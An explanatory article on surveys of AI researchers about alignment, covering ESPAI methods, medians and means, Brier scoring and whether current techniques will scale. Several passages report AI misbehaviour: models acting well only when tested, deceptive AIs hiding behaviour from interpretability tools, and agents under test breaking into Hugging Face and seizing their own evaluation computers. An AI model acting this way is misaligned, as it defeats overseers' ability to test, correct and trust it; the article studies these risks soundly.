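# Surveys of AI researchers on alignment, and how far their stated uncertainty can be trusted

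## What the surveys try to measure, and why the answers are hard to check

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. No one yet knows whether the methods that work today will still work once AI systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. For about a decade, surveys have asked researchers for numerical estimates on this and related questions, such as the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe.

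In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building AI far smarter than people, put the median view among AI researchers at "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He was drawing on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Scher's description left out part of the outcome ESPAI asks about: its wording is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive without any say in what happens.

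A figure of this kind is a stated probability, the number a person gives when asked how likely something is. It may differ from what the person believes or how they would bet.

### How developers align current systems

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. At that stage the model tends to be erratic and poor at following instructions, and most alignment techniques are applied afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first model further to give answers that the second scores highly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this assumes raters can recognise a good answer and the scoring model represents their preferences faithfully. In training on AI feedback, another model does some or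 all of the judging, using a "constitution", a set of principles written by people.

Two other families of methods, scalable oversight and interpretability, are less settled. Scalable oversight uses AI to extend human supervision to harder tasks. In debate, for instance, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge and training rewards the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In a variant from *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the supervisor only criticises the stronger model's work and need not solve or grade the whole task. Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that accompany a concept such as honesty, and can sometimes change the model's behaviour by altering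 those patterns.

### The claim at issue

An alignment technique scales, in the sense used here, if it keeps working as systems become much more capable than those researchers tested it on. Researchers dispute whether techniques that work on today's systems will also work on systems whose output people cannot reliably judge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes a billion lines of complicated code. An RLHF rater could still approve the code, but the approval would be weak evidence that it was safe.

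In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of it. He said another model's help was useful because the records were long, not because they were beyond human understanding. His colleague Jan Leike, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". It is uncertain how long this will last. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF who now heads the Alignment Research Center, said in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if development did not slow.

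Whether an alignment technique will scale is a narrower question than whether AI will turn out well. A company might skip a technique that scales because it wants to save money or time, or governments might halt development before a technique's failure to scale mattered. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written that the risk seems to him "very elastic to how much people try", in a line quoted by Transformer. A researcher's estimate of the probability of human extinction therefore combines a technical judgement with a political one, and nobody can recover the technical part from the total.

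### Why the claim resists testing

The most obvious obstacle is that the systems in question do not exist yet. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute say in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, where misbehaviour is often easy to catch. Experimenters can imitate the future gap by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger one in place of the superhuman system. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023, and Dung and Mai report that the strong model surpassed its supervisor, though not on every task. But experimenters can score such a test only because they know the right answers, and the claim is about tasks where nobody knows them.

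There are two reasons to doubt that success on weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. First, a more capable system can go wrong in more ways, so testers have more to check and can miss more. Second, human feedback rewards whatever looks right to the rater. When raters are good judges, what looks right is mostly right, but when they aren't, training favours the errors they fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues make the second argument about AI-written research, but it applies to any output that people grade but cannot check.

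A system may also behave well only when tested. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during cycling's crackdown on drugs because his operation for hiding them was unusually good. The same essay describes a "King Lear problem", named after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only once he had given his power away. An AI system may likewise be sincerely well behaved while humans are in control and behave differently when they are not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. If a system is either aligned or misaligned and able to recognise the test, and would pass 99 times in 100 in both cases, a pass does not change the odds that it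 is aligned.

Other fields can use imperfect tests because they can try again. Much of the optimists' case is that alignment researchers can try again too. Developers have released many models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and Leike argues that safeguards can improve step by step alongside them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, says in Transformer that alignment is easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Researchers also build "model organisms", models deliberately made to misbehave, so that they can practise on faults they already know are there.

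This evidence should move a stated probability somewhat, but it depends on failures being both visible and survivable. Hubinger notes that the misaligned behaviour found so far was easy to find because the models tended to put their reasoning in plain writing. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this condition will last, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake. A 2026 incident can be read either way. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. People noticed and investigated, as the optimists would predict. But in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would.

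The last obstacle concerns the forecasts more than the survey technique. If the worst happens, nobody will be alive, or in a position, to check them.

### What a probability means here, and how to score one

An insurer who gives a house a 1% chance of burning down this year has counted other houses. No such count exists for an AI takeover. Christiano says so of his own estimates: there is no quantitative model to consult and no class of similar past events, so any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". That does not make the number meaningless. Probability in this sense is a degree of belief, and the traditional way to pin one down is a bet. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% should think ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. (For human extinction the ticket is worthless even when it wins, so the bet gives no check on sincerity.)

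Degrees of belief can still be judged good or bad over many questions. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

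Suppose three people forecast ten events, of which one happens. Anna gave every event 10%. Her Brier score is the average of nine penalties of 0.1² and one of 0.9², which is 0.09. Ben gave every event 50% and scores 0.25. Carla gave 90% to the event that happened and 10% to each of the others, and scores 0.01. Anna is perfectly calibrated on this small set, but Carla's forecasts were more useful because she could tell which event was coming. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell which events will happen.

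It also rewards honesty. If a person believes an event has probability *p* and states *q*, the penalty they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and this is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Shading the number up or down makes the expected score worse.

When the rule is applied to extinction, the first term can never be scored, because it describes the world in which the event happens and nobody is left to compute it. Only the second term, *q*², can be scored, and it is smallest when *q* is zero. Survivors will therefore always find that whoever gave the lowest number did best, however reckless the number was. Survival would also be weak evidence about who had been right. A person who gave 1% expected to survive with probability 0.99 and a person who gave 10% with probability 0.90, so survival favours the first over the second by a factor of only 1.1.

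The scaling claim is slightly easier to check than the extinction claim, since a technique could fail on a very capable system in a contained way that people survive to record. That has not happened yet for the systems in question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes the same problem with forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, which have no settled cases to score. Forecasters have track records on shorter-term, more precise questions about AI, but good calibration on those may not transfer to distant, loosely worded ones.

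### Three things a researcher may be unsure of

Someone who answers "10%" on a survey may be unsure of the outcome, of how to model the problem, or of what the question means, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between these.

The familiar kind of uncertainty is about the outcome. A doctor may fully trust the survival figures for a disease and still not know whether a particular patient will live.

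Uncertainty about the model is more fundamental, and an example from Dung and Mai shows how much it can change an estimate. Suppose ten safety techniques protect a system, each has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is one in ten. A researcher who finds the two possibilities equally plausible should answer about 5%, which is half the correct figure if the techniques fail together and 500 million times too high if they fail independently. Two researchers could agree on every experiment so far and still give estimates that differ by a factor of a billion, because they disagree about whether the techniques share weak points.

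Christiano's figures illustrate how much an answer depends on what the question means. He told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. In his lectures he compared the risk to a coin flip if the world built AI as fast and as easily as it could. Patel also reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. These answers do not conflict, because the first covers only one year, the second assumes a reckless world, and the third considers current techniques one at a time, leaving out what researchers may invent in the meantime. A survey respondent has to infer such conditions from a sentence or two, and two people who infer different ones will seem to disagree about AI. Sarma and colleagues think that differing definitions account for some of the spread in expert forecasts, but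 by no means all of it. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### The people who answer

Surveys have put such questions to three main groups. Machine-learning authors are people who publish at the leading AI venues, whether or not they have worked on alignment. Alignment researchers build and test the techniques described above and know first-hand where they fail. Practised forecasters are skilled at turning evidence into probabilities but usually come from outside AI. They include "superforecasters", who have a measured record of unusual accuracy on questions that were later settled. It is unknown whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill matters more for a question like this one, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one against the other.

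## What machine-learning researchers say about alignment and its risks

ESPAI is the longest-running survey of what machine-learning authors expect from AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Besides the question about extinction, the survey has three about alignment itself, but the answers to those three provide little evidence about whether today's techniques will keep working.

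### How the survey works

For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 people on the list. They invited people based only on publication, so nobody at AI Impacts had to judge who counted as an expert. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

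The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Mentioning it might have made worried researchers keener to reply than unworried ones. The email did link to earlier waves of the survey, and some recipients would have recognised the organisers, but most people probably opened the survey without expecting to read about extinction.

The organisers also tested payment in a small trial, offering $50 (or a donation of the same size) to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. In all, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those the emails reached.

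No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. The software gives most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, so the survey can cover many topics and still take each person only about a quarter of an hour. A low count beside a question mostly reflects how few people were shown it, since AI Impacts found that, on average, 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it. Random assignment also lets the organisers test several wordings on comparable groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible.

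The surveyors test questions by having people take the survey beforehand and say aloud what they think each question means. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions in the 2023 wave were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. This makes the waves comparable, but it also means that respondents in the 2020s are still answering questions written for the AI of the mid-2010s, including those on alignment.

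### The three alignment questions

Respondents first read a summary of an argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2014. Suppose a city tells an AI system to cut travel times and doesn't mention noise or safety. Nothing in the instruction makes the system protect quiet or safety, so it may give up a great deal of either for slightly shorter trips. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and this matters more the more capable the system is.

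The survey then has three questions. One is "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Another is about how valuable it is "to work on this problem today", compared with other problems in AI. The last is "How hard do you think this problem is, compared to other problems in AI?"

In 2023, a majority of respondents considered alignment a very important problem (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%). A majority also thought it harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

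A researcher can consistently hold all three views, because the value of working on a problem now depends on how much progress the work would bring as well as on what is at stake. If a problem is very hard, a year of effort may achieve little. If it mainly concerns systems that do not exist yet, a researcher might reasonably think that some of the work should wait for them. Other respondents may have had their own research in mind when they read "other problems in AI", and the answers do not show which of these explanations is right.

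### What the answers leave out

Respondents answered all three questions on rating scales, so their answers are not probabilities. A respondent could call alignment "much harder" than other problems and still expect researchers to solve it in time. Two others could both call it unimportant for very different reasons, one because they think existing techniques are enough and the other because they do not expect AI to become powerful enough for alignment to matter.

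Russell's argument also covers only one part of alignment, instructions that omit something people care about. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may be good at inferring what an instruction omits, and a respondent who thinks so could rate Russell's problem as minor. The same respondent might be very worried about a model that understands what its developers want but does it only during tests, and none of the three questions covers that worry.

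Grace and colleagues do not report asking whether current alignment techniques will keep working on much more capable systems, though a few of their questions are closely related.

One survey question was whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of the 912 respondents thought this more likely than not, and the median answer was "unlikely", defined in the survey as a 10–40% chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to oversee AI by asking it to explain itself. But the question is about ordinary users, and a developer with access to a model's internals might do better.

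Another set of questions covered eleven traits that at least some leading systems might have in 2043. Of the respondents, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% thought the same about systems frequently surprising people. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power. Surprising behaviour makes oversight harder, but it need not be misaligned. For example, a chess program that finds a brilliant move surprises its programmers while doing exactly what they wanted.

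ESPAI also included a question about how quickly AI would improve after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. This speed matters for scaling because an alignment technique that fails gradually over thirty years leaves much more time for repairs than one that fails within two, though the estimates don't show whether the technique would fail.

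The question closest to alignment is a version of the extinction question, in which respondents estimate the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes human extinction or similar disempowerment. Their answers depend on both how likely they think people are to lose control and how likely they think such a failure is to end in catastrophe. Suppose one respondent thinks people will fail to control advanced AI with probability 20%, and that half of such failures would be catastrophic. Another thinks they will fail with probability 80%, but that only one failure in eight would be catastrophic. Both should answer 10%, so the survey would show them agreeing even though they have very different views on alignment.

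Even a respondent's probability of losing control would not show whether they expect current alignment techniques to scale, because it allows for techniques not yet invented. To find that out, a survey would have to specify that developers used only current techniques, on a system whose work people could no longer judge.

### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

ESPAI has three versions of the extinction question, and each respondent gets one. The versions differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit. The 2023 answers were as follows.

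| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" (the general version) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts takes the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust, and argues that a 5% risk within a century implies at least 5% over all time. That is sound as far as it goes, but the answers to the two versions conflict. If people fail to control AI and this causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction too, so the version about control should get the lower probability. Its mean was instead higher, by more than chance would easily explain. No individual was inconsistent, because different people answered the two versions. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

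The organisers ran the survey again in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The title of AI Impacts' report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, sums up their reading of the results. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports the figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general version of the question, the median was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%. Of those people, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives the same mean and median, rounded, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

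The 10% median, which matches Aaron Scher's figure, fairly represents the middle respondent's answer in late 2024. It can't show what the same researchers thought when the results appeared about 21 months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five researchers answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18.2%, much as in the 2024 wave. If the most worried researcher then raises their answer from 55% to 95%, the mean rises to 26.2% but the median stays at 10%.

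A very unworried person can't move the mean nearly as much. If the one who said 1% switched to one in a million, the mean would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. When most answers are near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100, outliers have far more room above than below. The 2023 results have this shape. The general version had a median of 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points. Since no answer can be below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have given 19% or more.

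The median also has a weakness, which is that small changes in a few answers can move it a lot. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If two dozen of them had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, while the mean would have moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the mean can make a worried minority's view look typical. It is better to have both, along with the shares of respondents who answered above 10% and above 25%.

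### Hope and fear in the same person

Before the extinction question, respondents answer a broader one about HLMI. They assume that someone will build it and divide 100% probability among outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68.3% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48.4% of these net optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome. AI Impacts says in its summary of the results that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

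A person who expects AI to be very powerful, and is unsure whether people will direct it well, should give weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Suppose they put 80% on people keeping control of AI, with half of those futures turning out extremely good, and 20% on people losing control, with half of those turning out extremely bad. They should then answer 40% for extremely good and 10% for extremely bad. Both numbers would be low for someone who believed that AI would not change the world very much. A researcher can therefore give a high probability of disaster and still be very enthusiastic about the technology, so it is a mistake to sort researchers into two camps by that one number.

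The format of the question also seems to matter. When respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction. Having to divide up the total may discourage people from giving the worst outcomes a very high probability. If so, some of the very high answers to the extinction question come from asking about extinction alone.

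### Concern, safety research and the pace of development

The 2024 wave also asked respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 46% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for a powerful AI with wrongly set goals, which is close to Russell's problem. That is a large share for a scenario that many outside the field regard as science fiction, but more respondents chose those ratings for AI making it easier to spread false information (83%) and for its use to manipulate public opinion on a large scale (77%).

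These ratings are hard to compare with the probabilities. Grace and colleagues point out, about the same question in 2023, that a scenario may seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Misinformation already exists, so a respondent can be sure that it deserves concern. To rate a takeover, the respondent has to weigh a small chance against an enormous loss, and the survey gives no instructions on how to do that.

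When a survey asks an open question, very few researchers may mention extinction. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That figure and the 51% from ESPAI are both compatible with a typical researcher who thinks about other problems most days but, if asked, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Journalists could still use the first figure to argue that hardly anyone in the field is worried, or the second to argue that half of it is.

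In 2023 the organisers asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. 44% answered "to a large extent", and another 10.7% answered "almost entirely". The question did not specify which concerns it meant. Respondents could give either answer and still see a real chance of catastrophe if they thought the public worried about the wrong things.

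Respondents agreed more about safety research. In 2024, 72% said it should get more or much more priority. But the definition is broad. The 2023 survey defined safety research as any AI research mainly "aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway. Its examples included work on making models understandable and on existential risk, but also policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, and half the respondents saw an added example about bias and fairness. Someone who wanted more work only on biased hiring software could therefore be part of the majority. The question also asked about priority relative to the present, so respondents did not have to say what society should do less of. Respondents were much less enthusiastic when asked the more specific question about alignment, which did involve a comparison with other work in AI.

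Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress, despite their concern about risk. When asked which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, including 9% who chose "much slower". In the 2023 wording, respondents had to assume that a change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption excludes one of the main practical objections to slowing down, which is that a careful developer would fall behind a reckless one. The answers therefore describe an ideal pace, and a person who chose "slower" might well oppose a pause by one company or country.

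Some polls from autumn 2026 suggest a stronger wish to slow down, but they are far smaller than ESPAI. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers, and the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 experts. Even with random samples, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points in the first poll and 14 in the second. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is higher than ESPAI's 34%, and opinion may have shifted after a year of serious incidents. But preferring a slower pace worldwide is different from wanting to stop the most advanced projects, and unless comparable samples are asked the same question, the gap could come from the wording or from who replied.

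## What alignment researchers say about whether current techniques will scale

Surveys of alignment researchers are far smaller than ESPAI, and none of the main ones included a direct question about whether current techniques will keep working on systems whose output people can't judge. Their questions covered related matters, such as whether the field is on track or how likely extinction is.

### Surveys from 2021 to early 2025

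In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and got 44 replies. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable overall than it might have been, one because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and the other because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports a median of 20% for too little research and 30% for systems not doing what people wanted, with means of about 30% and 40%.

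A note to respondents defined "enough" research by comparing our future with that of a world that made an enormous effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. A respondent who thought alignment was impossible should therefore have given a low answer about research, since no amount of it would help, and a high one about AI systems not doing what people wanted. One respondent, who answered 26% to the first question and 66% to the second, gave three reasons for the gap. Two were that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, and that aligned systems might always be less capable and lose out to rivals. Only the third, that the problem might have no solution, is about whether alignment techniques can work at all.

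Answers also varied a lot between organisations. On the question about systems not doing what people wanted, respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, and those who named OpenAI averaged about 21%. Both groups were small, but their members were presumably reading much the same research.

AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 people in spring 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) say in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that they recruited almost all of them through forum posts. AE Studio offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* defines eligible respondents as alignment researchers with current grant funding. AE Studio donated $3,720, enough for 93 people, so perhaps a quarter of the sample did not meet that definition.

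On a five-point agreement scale, respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree" for a statement that the field was "on track" to solve alignment before anyone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). They also tended to disagree that current research covers the range of plausible approaches. That finding suits a company looking for neglected approaches. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

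The same people were fairly hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, and more hopeful than they expected their colleagues to be. Bensinger had also overestimated his colleagues' pessimism. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a catastrophe from unsolved technical problems. Of the 19 such researchers who responded, 11 (58%) did. Alignment researchers often seem to think their field is gloomier than it is, which is a reason to be careful when one of them describes what "the field" believes.

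In the winter of 2024–25, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security from a list of 105, and 53 rated at least one. They rated how much solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored high on both, averaging 4.67 and 4.22 out of 5 across nine raters. Eight areas were rated important but not tractable on that budget, including eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

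Many areas had only three or four raters, so the exact scores mean little. But the pattern matters for scaling, because developers could get better at monitoring agents and still have no way to learn what a model knows once its work is too complicated for people to follow.

### Surveys in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The respondents had already chosen to devote their careers to such risks. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

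The question did not mention AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another attributed most of their probability to events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the probability that alignment techniques will fail.

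The summit survey also asked whether people working on these risks should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, while people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78. Asked to choose up to three fields that should get significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research. These answers don't necessarily reflect confidence in current techniques, since a person can think alignment is unsolved and still think additional resources would do more good elsewhere. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

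Memos attendees wrote for the summit came closer to the scaling question. Some attendees argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in recent models. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned and that more capable models with the same faults would threaten humanity's existence. The survey didn't measure how many attendees held each view.

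Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls on disputed questions in alignment in summer 2026. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* gives the results of the second round, in which 14 named researchers answered privately and members of the public voted on a forum. The public cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, about 96 per statement.

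One statement was that "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools", for example by moving those behaviours into patterns that the tools do not capture. Among forum voters, 84% agreed. The panel was split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. CaML told forum voters to treat percentage agreement as probability, with the neutral point at 50%. If the panellists did the same, they gave the statement an average probability of 54%.

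This result is the closest of these to a direct answer about scaling, but it covers only one family of techniques and assumes that the AI is deceptive, without measuring how likely that is. CaML told forum voters to think about roughly the next two years unless a statement specified otherwise, so the 84% may not describe their views on much more capable systems. CaML also added clarifications after the panel had answered, which could explain some of the gap between the two groups. The panel is also not typical of the field, since one reader counted about five members who mainly study animals or digital minds.

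The panellists' comments partly explain the split. One thought that deceptive AIs would evade interpretability tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AIs great influence over training. If developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects a deceptive pattern, the model can improve its score either by becoming honest or by representing the deception in a form the tool misses. Developers can avoid teaching the model to hide deception this way by keeping the tool out of training. Whether interpretability scales may therefore depend partly on how developers use it. Another panellist expected an arms race between models and tools.

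### What each kind of answer reveals and hides

An agreement scale is quick to answer and shows which way a group leans, but people can choose the same answer for opposite reasons. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, the first round of CaML's polls, included the statement "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. People who thought techniques applied later were enough should disagree, and so should people who thought only a completely new approach would work. Brazilek confirmed in the comments that "disagree" covered both. Michael Dickens, who was later on CaML's panel, wrote there, "I do not expect that any current alignment approach is going to work", which would put him on the same side of the scale as people who think later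 techniques are enough.

Asking voters to treat agreement as probability helps only if they interpret the statement the same way. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026), said his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. A vote in the middle could also come either from someone who has studied the matter and thinks the chances are even, or from someone who has no idea.

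A probability of catastrophe is easier to compare between people and to weigh against other risks, but it combines every way things could go wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which doesn't show whether he expects current techniques to fail.

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gave a 5–8% chance of human extinction from AI (down from 40–50%), even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Because this estimate excludes future discoveries, it reflects his view of current techniques more directly than an ordinary probability of extinction would. Transformer, which reports the estimate, also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination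 and heavy investment in safety. Greenblatt therefore thinks it would take a very large effort to bring the risk down to about the level Dalrymple expects without further progress.

Even Dalrymple's figure, like the answers to ESPAI's question about control, doesn't show how often a failure would lead to extinction. If only one failure in ten led to extinction, a 5–8% chance of extinction would imply a 50–80% chance that current techniques fail.

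Another way to express uncertainty is to describe scenarios in which alignment is easy, middling or hard, as Anthropic did in its 2023 statement of its views on AI safety. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, success requires a great deal of further work, and in the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic did not assign probabilities to the three scenarios, but a survey could ask for them.

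Two hypothetical researchers, Dana and Erik, do give probabilities. Both think that in a middling world, researchers have a two-in-three chance of finding the missing ideas in time. They also think catastrophe is 60% likely if alignment is still unsolved when very powerful AI arrives, and that it won't happen if alignment is solved by then.

| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Easy world: current techniques scale | 20% | 60% |
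| Middling world: success requires new ideas | 70% | 10% |
| Hard world: nothing works in time | 10% | 30% |
| Alignment solved in time | 67% | 67% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if there are no new ideas | 48% | 24% |

Dana and Erik would give the same answer to a survey question about catastrophe, although Erik thinks current techniques will probably scale and Dana thinks they probably won't. Their answers differ when the question adds the condition that nobody has any new ideas, and how they spread their probabilities over possible worlds explains why. But people may draw the boundaries between those worlds differently. If debate between AI systems worked only after years of modification, one researcher might call it a current technique and another a new idea.

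### Why "not on track" and "will not scale" are different claims

AE Studio's statement would not have distinguished Dana from Erik either. Both give a 67% chance that researchers will solve alignment in time, so both could answer "somewhat agree". Dana thinks today's techniques will probably fail, but that researchers will probably replace them before it matters.

A researcher can also expect the field's techniques to scale and still think the field is not on track. A technique might work on superhuman systems even if no one can show beforehand that it will. Someone who considers a problem solved only when people have good reason to trust the solution would then say that the field is behind.

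Whether the field is on track also depends on when AGI arrives. Most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect it within five years. A researcher who came to expect it sooner should become less confident that the field will finish in time, but need not change their view of whether a particular technique would work on a given system.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay that predates these 2026 debates, describes the field as not on track, but alignment as a solvable problem that researchers can study scientifically as models improve. Jan Leike of Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *Transformer*: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

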